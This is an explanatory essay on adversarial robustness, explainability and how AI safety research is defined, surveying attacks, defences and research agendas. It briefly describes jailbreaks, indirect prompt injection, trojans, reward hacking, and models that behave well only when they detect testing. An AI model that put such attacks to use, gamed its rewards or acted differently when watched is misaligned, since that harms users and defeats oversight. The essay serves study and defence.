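# Adversarial robustness, explainability and the boundaries of AI safety research

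## What adversarial robustness, explainability and AI safety mean

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. Explainability, or explainable AI (XAI), covers methods for giving people reasons for a model's outputs. People often call research on both subjects "AI safety", but much of it developed in computer security, computer vision and natural language processing, where researchers had their own reasons for doing it and mostly didn't use the label. Whether the two subjects count as safety research depends partly on facts about the research and partly on what the terms mean.

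### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly, searched for small changes that would raise its error, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the failure was not an accident of one training run.

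The definition is easy to write down. Let $x$ be the image, as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and ordinary training pushes it down. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image and wants the loss as high as possible, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change:

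$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single entry in $\delta$, so the limit means no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. If a change $\delta$ within this limit makes the classifier choose a label other than $y$, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the usual limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this limit for its public ranking of robust classifiers. Computers store each colour value in eight bits, which gives 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. The attacker may move each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit is there to ensure that the picture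 still shows what it showed before, and changes this small meet that requirement.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why such small changes are enough by using the simplest kind of model, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, so every change moves the total in the same direction. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, changing each value by $\epsilon$ moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so when $\epsilon$ is 8/255 the total moves by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same effect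 to occur. This explanation is probably incomplete, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described a field that struggles to explain fully why these vulnerabilities exist.

Researchers measure a whole model's robustness by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, and calculating the share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that the others missed.

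### Adversarial training

The best-known defence builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the change to each image that raises the loss the most. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible.

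In practice, the training program takes a batch of images and shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats both steps a few times (seven in the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues). Then it updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, as in ordinary training. For the next batch, it computes new changes using the updated model. If the true worst-case loss on an image is small, no allowed change to that image can fool the model, but this procedure only approximates the worst case.

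This formula contains inputs, labels and a loss, but no term for harm. Mądry and colleagues trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on such problems from 1939. The formula's early users wanted it for more than defence. Goodfellow and colleagues valued adversarial training partly because it also lowered the error on unaltered handwritten digits.

### Threat models

The limit $\epsilon$ is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a threat model part of any defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits can defeat any defence. For instance, Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every image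 a uniform grey.

Attackers' goals differ more than the formula suggests. Someone who writes malware wants a virus detector to classify it as harmless and has no interest in making the detector flag harmless programs. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, puts "gray-box" attackers in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case. They take this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for a secret, such as a key, that its owner can easily replace.

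The small-change threat model is still in use, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adopts it as the established one. It does not describe a realistic attacker, who has no reason to limit how much each pixel changes. Its defenders argue only that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. Passing the test is necessary for robustness to realistic attacks but far from sufficient. Results under one threat model also do not carry over to another, which is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

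### From images to language models

Large language models, which take in and produce text, gave attackers new goals. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material that the model reads. For example, a web page that an assistant program is summarising might contain a line telling it to forward the user's emails. The model may obey because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call the web-page case *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more widely, for untrusted text that overrides a developer's instructions.

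When researchers moved from images to language models, they almost always dropped the limit $\epsilon$ and let the attacker write anything. The limit was needed for images because it ensured that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. Without it, an attacker could swap in a picture of a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct. A request for bomb-making instructions needs no such limit, since the developer wants the model to refuse however the user words it. Many researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made the image problem pointless because anyone can retrain a classifier to perform badly.

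Successful attacks also became harder to recognise. Researchers can detect misclassification by comparing two labels, but someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers commonly give that task to another language model. Some answers count as successes but reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses, such as when it repeats a harmful sentence the user has just typed.

Rando and colleagues conclude that the field now works on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They also report a fair reply, that researchers could have studied toy versions of the jailbreak problem, such as attacks of fixed length, but chose to work on the real one. Jailbreaks matter for the boundary of safety research because their definition involves harm. Researchers must decide which outputs are harmful before they can judge whether a jailbreak worked, whereas they can judge an image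 attack without any such decision. Prompt injection stays closer to ordinary computer security, since an investigator can often check whether the assistant took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

### Three kinds of explanation

Unlike adversarial robustness, which has the worst-case loss, explainability has no single quantity that everyone agrees to raise or lower. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three threads according to what researchers want to know.

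Post-hoc methods are meant to explain why a trained model made a particular decision. A saliency map does this for a picture by marking the pixels that most influenced the output. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them; a good saliency map of such a photograph would highlight the fingers. Many of these maps are based on how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, a calculation closely related to the attacker's.

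LIME, another post-hoc method, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a lending model's average score is 50 points. For one applicant, the expected score is 60 given only the income, 40 given only the debts, and 45 given both. Income adds 10 points if it is considered first and 5 if it is considered second, so its share is the average, 7.5. Debts subtract 10 points if they are considered first and 15 if they are considered second, so their share is −12.5. The shares add up to −5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

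A lender could avoid the puzzle by using a model simple enough to read directly. If a decision tree checks income, then debts, then years in the current job, the applicant can follow the branches to the refusal. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, can also be read directly if they have few enough inputs. But this limits the kinds of model the lender can use, and for more complex tasks, such as writing essays, no one has a decision tree that works.

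Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. In one well-known example, a language model processing a text that contains "Ada Lovelace" tends to predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Researchers traced this to induction heads, a combination of components that locates the earlier occurrence of the current word and picks out the word that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use this example to show how much a strict standard would demand. The heads are only part of the mechanism, and a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern.

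A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. The probe predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence. If it does well, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

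Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of candidate features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as individual neurons, which suggested that the individual neuron is not a special unit of meaning.

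### AI safety, and three forms of the question

In its broad use, "AI safety" covers any harm from AI, including biased hiring software, leaked medical records and a car that misreads a road sign. In its narrow use, it covers only catastrophic harm from advanced systems, such as help with a biological attack or an AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the broad use and observes that many researchers who would endorse it if asked still treat bias and privacy as marginal. Robustness and explainability are relevant to both kinds of harm. Misreading a road sign and giving weapon instructions in response to a jailbreak are both failures of robustness, and a method for looking inside a model might help explain a rejected loan application or check an advanced system for deception.

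The question of whether such work is safety research takes three forms. One is about the project's aim. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons to study defences against adversarial examples: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning remains from human abilities. The same defence, tested with the same formula, could appear in papers written for any of these reasons. Only the first two are obviously connected to preventing harm.

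Another version of the question is about the work's effect. A project that began in curiosity may end up preventing accidents, and a well-intentioned one may do little except make models more capable. Answering this version requires measuring what the work changed, regardless of the intentions behind it.

The remaining form classifies research by the community that does it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, one of which covers whatever is produced by a particular community that grew out of AI safety. In their own history, they sort papers by the lead authors' background and networks, separating those who came in through the alignment community (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) from those with close ties to academic computational linguistics. Under the community-based meaning, two groups could train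 the same probe on the same model and only one of them would be doing mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) avoids this by defining the field through the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be causal and open to refutation, whoever gives it.

The three forms can give different answers about one project. For example, a computer-vision group might improve adversarial training to win a place in a public ranking, and a car maker might then use the method to prevent crashes. The work would count as safety research by its effect but not by its aim, and by community it would belong to computer vision. The forms also require different evidence. Researchers' and funders' writing gives evidence of aims, authorship and citations give evidence of community, and experiments are needed to establish effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini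 point out that the label matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, which projects get priority, and whom governments consult as experts.

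## Six proposed criteria for what counts as safety research

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding whether a project is AI safety research. Most of these tests use one or more of six criteria: the project's aim, the severity of the harm it addresses, its methods, the source of the harm, its effect on safety compared with capabilities (what a model can do), and whether someone would have done the work anyway.

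### Aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the aim criterion, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this criterion, a project is safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. This is the broad use of "AI safety", which covers harm of any kind.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from philosophy to explain why many researchers would accept this definition but do not follow it. The *manifest* concept is the one people believe they are applying, and the *operative* concept is the one that determines how they sort cases. As evidence, they quote definitions and mission statements. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, described a field that prevents accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's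 prospects. The quotations show how some prominent people and organisations describe the field, but they are weaker evidence of how researchers in general sort actual projects, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini picked examples rather than taking a sample.

Their main argument, though, is about which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and it does not depend on usage. They say that a good concept should explain what unites the research people already regard as central to AI safety, and that adopting it should help reduce harm from AI.

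On the first test, they point out that philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power looks nothing like technical work on detecting unusual inputs, but both aim to prevent harm from AI. A narrower definition would separate research that belongs together. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material.

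For the second test, they imagine three research communities. The first sets its priorities, and chooses the experts who advise governments, purely by how much harm the work is likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. They consider the objection that a broad field would pay less attention to catastrophes, and reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, although they suspect it would not.

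This comparison is weaker than it seems. The first community does best because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as choosing well, but researchers could accept the broad definition and still spend their money badly. Narrow fields can also be useful. Nobody thinks cardiology makes people less healthy by leaving out cancer. The argument is stronger against a narrow field that advises governments on AI harm in general.

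Another problem is that researchers can easily claim a particular aim. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and three colleagues published a list of safety problems for academic readers, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Hendrycks later presented many of the same problems in a forum post as ways to reduce that risk. This need not be dishonest, but someone who read only the first document would have had an incomplete idea of what the research was for.

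Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider it gatekeeping when a narrower definition admits only one of two papers with similar experiments because only that one relates its results to future systems. Their aim criterion has much the same problem, since it could admit a paper that mentions preventing harm and exclude a similar one that mentions only a better score.

### Severity and method

Under the severity criterion, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception and reject, work is safety research only if the harm it addresses is catastrophic. The best argument for it is that some catastrophes are irreversible. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging whether research reduces existential risk, explain this with "nines of reliability". If $p$ is the probability of getting through a year without a catastrophe, the number of nines is

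$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A probability of 99% has two nines and 99.9% has three. If the yearly risk stays constant, going from two nines to three raises the average wait for a catastrophe from 100 years to 1,000. People can accept some rate of failure in most products, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no risk of extinction is acceptable, so each further nine remains worth a great deal of effort.

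According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), AI companies apply a version of this criterion in the policies that determine when they must act on a risk. These policies mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Silva and Oduro object that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is judging. They argue that anti-Black racism is also catastrophic, and that the field treats it as mere "bias" because of whom it harms. Even if one rejects parts of their account, judging severity still requires deciding whether to add up many separate injuries or count only single large events, and forecasts cannot settle that choice.

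The severity criterion also depends on forecasts. Adversarial training of an image classifier addresses a catastrophe only if the method will help with far more capable systems, and nobody can test that yet. People who apply the criterion therefore tend to go by the type of model. When Silva and Oduro sorted papers using the companies' definition, they counted robustness as safety for language models but only as reliability for narrow vision models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for technical research, likewise leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The type of model is convenient to use but a poor guide to severity, since a car crash is worse than most chatbot errors.

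The method criterion, or Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify how a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each harm is, and look for ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the criterion has to concern these methods, because if the two fields shared only the goal of reducing harm, it would be the aim criterion again. The method criterion is much easier to apply than the aim criterion, because anyone can check the methods in a paper, whereas motives are hidden.

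Hendrycks and Mazeika, who draw heavily on safety engineering, show where robustness and explainability would fit. They break risk into three parts:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being far from any town, or vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, robustness reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure by revealing hazards in time, and Hendrycks and Mazeika include research on making models understandable in this category.

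Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the criterion excludes too much. Philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power does not use engineering methods, and neither does a proposal to license large models. One could define "method" more broadly to include both. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that accidents have many interacting causes, including budgets and workplace culture, and that it is a mistake to demand a direct link between each project and a specific failure. But under such a broad definition, almost anything that makes an organisation more careful would qualify.

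### The source of the harm

The source-of-harm criterion classes work on accidental harm as safety and work on deliberate attack as security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, noise has changed the message. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

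*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two kinds of harm also call for different reasoning. Engineers can usually estimate the frequency of accidents from past data because accidents, unlike attackers, do not adapt. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen every time once an attacker knows how to cause it, so security researchers prefer to plan for the worst case. The formula for adversarial training, in which the attacker picks the most damaging change allowed, follows this security reasoning. Lin and colleagues accordingly put adversarial robustness under security and explainability, including LIME and SHAP, under safety.

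This distinction helps answer a common complaint about jailbreak research, that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the model's refusal is worth protecting in itself. If an attacker can overcome it, security has failed even if the advice is harmless. Studying such failures now also prepares developers for models whose advice would be dangerous.

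Funders and governments also distinguish safety from security, but real cases often fall between the two. Qi and colleagues mention people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement and are neither ordinary users nor serious attackers. Security failures can also cause safety failures, for example when someone hacks a car and it crashes. Qi and colleagues therefore want risk management to cover both, whatever people call them.

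A harder case involves no human attacker. Developers often train one model to score the behaviour of another, and the second may learn to get high scores in ways the developers did not intend. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare an advanced system that does this to a white-box attacker, because it would find every flaw in the scoring. Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, such as hackers, criminals and states. They would therefore have to classify this problem as safety, even though the remedy might be the same adversarial training that they classify as security.

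### Effect on safety and capabilities

A project can meet any of these criteria and still achieve nothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead propose judging work by its effects. Under their differential criterion, work is safety research if it improves safety more than it improves capabilities. They start from the observation that greater capability can help or harm, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but also lets a malicious user do more. If a project raises a safety score only by making the model more capable, it may not have made anyone safer.

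Consider a hypothetical classifier that labels 75% of ordinary pictures correctly and detects 60% of unusual inputs. One change raises detection to 70% and leaves accuracy the same. Another raises detection to 70% and accuracy to 85%, but suppose all models with 85% accuracy detect about 70% of unusual inputs. Only the first change is differential safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both quantities and recommend that the most cautious researchers avoid raising capabilities at all. How closely robustness scores follow general capability is an empirical question.

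Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study future safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that existing models offer plenty of important problems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. They say less in response to the objection that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release models sooner. They note that many companies had no safety research team in 2022, and they advise the field to guard against this risk later.

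A more basic objection is that a project could pass this test and still do harm. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel could do 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. Research that advances both alignment and capabilities might then be harmful even if it advances alignment more, because the advanced AI would arrive earlier and leave less time for the slow tasks. The numbers are made up, but the argument depends only on the assumption that some of the work cannot be sped up.

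The effects are also hard to predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment method. A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* observes that it also seems to have made models considerably more capable. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds that the outcome depends on who uses an idea and how. A commenter on the post about differential development warns that because most of the expected benefits lie in the future, researchers can justify any conclusion and will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

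Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that the confusion comes from the terms themselves. "Alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and it is much less clear what they mean when applied to a piece of research.

### What would have happened anyway

Under the counterfactual criterion, work is safety research if ordinary scientific or commercial motives would not have produced it. The idea comes from advice on choosing research problems. If companies would pay for some research anyway, one more safety researcher working on it changes little. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this factor neglectedness. They expect problems to be neglected when the harm falls on outsiders or lies far in the future, or when the subject is not respectable. In 2022 they rated twelve problems from one to three dots, giving adversarial robustness and transparency three each for importance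 but one each for neglectedness.

However, neglect changes over time, which makes it more useful for deciding what to fund next than for defining a field. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated the neglect of interpretability at 8 out of 10 for 2015 and 6 for 2020, and predicted 2 for 2030. These are one person's estimates, but if they are roughly right, the same experiment on the same model could be safety research in 2015 and ordinary research in 2030. Oddly, success would also disqualify a subject. If safety researchers convinced companies to pay for defences against jailbreaks, those defences would stop being safety research. Even alignment might not qualify for long, since companies want systems that do what their users intend.

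### The criteria applied to four projects

Four invented projects show how much the choice of criterion matters. A university group uses adversarial training to make an image classifier more robust, and measures its success on standard photographs. Researchers at a bank design explanations that help applicants appeal when the bank's model refuses them a loan. An AI company trains a separate filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Another company's researchers search a language model's internal computations for a hidden objective, a goal that does not show in its answers.

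| Criterion | Adversarial training | Loan explanations | Weapons filter | Search for a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Only if the group wants to prevent harm; a better score is not enough | Disputed: the aim is an appeal, not a safer model | Yes: the aim is to prevent attacks | Yes: the aim is to stop the model before it acts on the objective |
| Severity | Only if the method will help with much more capable systems | No, unless many separate refusals add up to a catastrophe | Yes: a biological attack could kill very many people | Yes, if such an objective could lead to catastrophe |
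| Method | Yes: it tests for a known type of failure and reduces it | Only if the bank uses appeals to find faults in the model | Yes: it puts a barrier in front of a known hazard | Yes: it inspects a system for a suspected fault |
| Source of harm | Security: an attacker chooses the changes | Safety: nobody attacked the model | Security: the user intends the harm | Safety if the objective arose by accident, security if someone planted it |
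| Differential | Probably: robustness rises and ordinary accuracy tends to fall | Unclear: capabilities stay the same, but so may safety | Yes: it blocks harm and leaves the model's abilities alone | Probably, but the findings might also help to build better models |
| Counterfactual | No: computer-vision researchers do this anyway | Unclear: banks gain little from appeals, but customers may demand them | Doubtful: the company also wants to avoid scandal and lawsuits | Probably: few customers would ask for it |

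Hendrycks and Mazeika applied their own risk questionnaire to a real case much like the adversarial training project, the paper by Mądry and colleagues. They concluded that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, partly because it makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images and more expensive to train. These drawbacks count in the method's favor, but Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that they are also why most image classifiers in practice are trained without it. They connect the method to catastrophe through the scoring problem, in which an advanced AI exploits flaws in the measure of human values it has to satisfy. They concede that limits on the size of a change may be irrelevant to that problem, but hope the general technique will help.

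Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research broadly, but they argue that their definition excludes much work on the ethics of AI because its goal is not to reduce harm. Some of that work asks who may legitimately hold power, for example, or designs new forms of political representation. Explaining loan decisions can also have other goals. An explanation can be valuable for its own sake, if people are owed an account of decisions that affect them. It can also serve recourse, by helping people understand and challenge a decision. They say work on recourse does not necessarily aim to explain a model well enough to reduce future harm, so it may fall outside safety.

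This exclusion is questionable, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant and a successful appeal undoes at least some of that harm. If the bank also used the appeals to find and correct the model's mistakes, the project would clearly meet the aim criterion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for this, since they accept that a project can belong to several fields. But then nobody can classify an explanation method without knowing how the bank intends to use it.

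The weapons filter counts as security research under the source-of-harm criterion, although most people would readily call it safety research. Lin and colleagues are not quite consistent here, because they list content filters as safety tools and defences against jailbreaks as security tools, and a weapons filter is both a content filter and a defence against jailbreaks.

The search for a hidden objective does best overall, but researchers may not know until the search is over whether they were working on security, because someone planted the objective, or on safety, because it arose by accident in training. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend practising on trojans, behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only on a secret signal. A method that finds trojans might also find accidental objectives.

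### Joining AI ethics and AI safety

The loan explanations and the search for a hidden objective would normally belong to different research communities. Research on discrimination, privacy and accountability is usually called AI ethics. Silva and Oduro followed this custom when they sorted papers, classing explanations for affected people as ethics and interpretability that gives general insight into models as safety.

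Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the communities to merge. They think researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and safety funders should support work that doesn't mention catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller also look for ways to unite the fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

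In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a more modest proposal, critical bridging, in which the two sides state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together. They contrast this with three unproductive ways of handling the division: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the disagreement, and sharing conferences while talking past each other. Even the last does harm, they warn, because a neat division of labour, with fairness for one group and alignment for the other, lets problems that involve both go unnoticed. They concentrate on shared problems rather than on connecting the communities or their values directly, and they expect closer communities to follow. Their review of published papers found that both fields worry about transparency.

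Explainability is an obvious candidate for a shared research programme, since a refused applicant and a team looking for a hidden objective both need to know what a model's output depended on. But the applicant needs an explanation that is easy to understand and act on, while the team needs one that is accurate about the model's computations, even if only specialists can follow it. A shared programme would have to decide which kind of explanation to work on first. Silva and Oduro have a similar concern about their own subject, worrying that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on safety's existing terms.

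## How research agendas, funders and laws classify the two subjects

People who write research agendas, funding calls and laws have to decide what belongs to AI safety, even if nobody has settled on a criterion. Their documents are good evidence of what an institution wants to study, pay for or regulate, but poor evidence of whether the work reduces harm, because a project funded as safety research may still protect nobody.

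### Three early agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was written for machine-learning researchers and covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and its owners can't check every decision (scalable oversight). While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Methods it learned in offices might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use).

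Neither adversarial robustness nor explanation is among the five problems. The closest is robustness to distributional shift, where developers train a model on data from one distribution, $p_0$, and people then use it on data from another, $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on $p^*$ and to recognise when it is performing badly. Nobody chooses $p^*$ to make the model fail, whereas the attacker in the formula for adversarial examples looks for the worst input within the limit.

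"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves security and transparency off its main list of problems. It gives them one line each near the end, among related problems that also include privacy, fairness, abuse and policy. Security covers what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, and transparency covers how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. The brief treatment probably does not reflect a low opinion of either subject. Amodei and colleagues say that they strongly support work on security, and Olah, one of the paper's lead authors, worked on transparency himself and wrote or co-wrote two of the four works cited for it.

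They also separate security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face-recognition system is attacking someone else's model, while a criminal who trains a model to break into websites is abusing their own. Jailbreaks don't fit this division well, because the user attacks a company's model to misuse it.

Two years later, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the scheme with a robotic vacuum cleaner. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt, it may puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly, which is a failure of specification. If it breaks a vase because its training included nothing like one, that is a failure of robustness. Assurance covers whether people can interpret how the robot chooses its actions and whether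 they can switch it off.

Interpretability had thus moved from the list of related topics into one of the three main categories, as a way to keep control of a system. The DeepMind researchers also counted inputs designed to trick a model as a robustness problem, so their classification now included both subjects. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups safety problems into the same three categories.

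The next agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), was a list of problems for academic readers that Hendrycks later presented as a way to reduce existential risk. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. It defines safety research as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare but extreme ones. It divides this research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

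Adversarial robustness now had a section of its own, with examples from security such as burglars and malware that evade a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues warned the field against concentrating on small changes to an image, since someone trying to evade a copyright detector can rotate the picture instead. They also suggested that systems built to withstand the worst an attacker can do might cope better with rare accidents. If so, the distinction between attacks and accidents would matter less for research.

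Explanation falls under monitoring, where its purpose is to help the people who operate a hazardous system, rather than someone like the loan applicant, who doesn't operate it. One task is to find trojans, such as one that makes a face-recognition system admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Operators who are warned about unusual behaviour also need possible explanations for it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the 2021 agenda has a wider scope than the 2016 one because it adds monitoring and systemic effects. Adversarial robustness became part of safety in these documents because their remit widened from accidents to attacks, not because defences had begun to work. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves reported that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks.

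### Current agendas

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and only risks that arise at the frontier of their capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower 2026 scope includes both malicious use and malfunctions, so Bengio and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a safety matter.

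No chapter title names robustness or interpretability, but two of the main findings show why people might want them. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards are of little use if a simple jailbreak defeats them. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, watching its behaviour is not enough, which is a reason to examine its internal computations.

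*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ask for research more directly. They came out of conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, each with more than 100 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Both editions define a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. This definition covers both distributional shift, which was part of the 2016 agenda, and adversarial attacks, which that agenda set aside. The editions differ in where they place robustness research and in how much they expect of it.

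| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against harmful inputs | Part of a broad section on robustness; adversarial training is the principal technique | A section of its own; adversarial training is standard but flawed |
| Testing by attack | Under robustness testing, with the label "security" | Under red-teaming, without that label |
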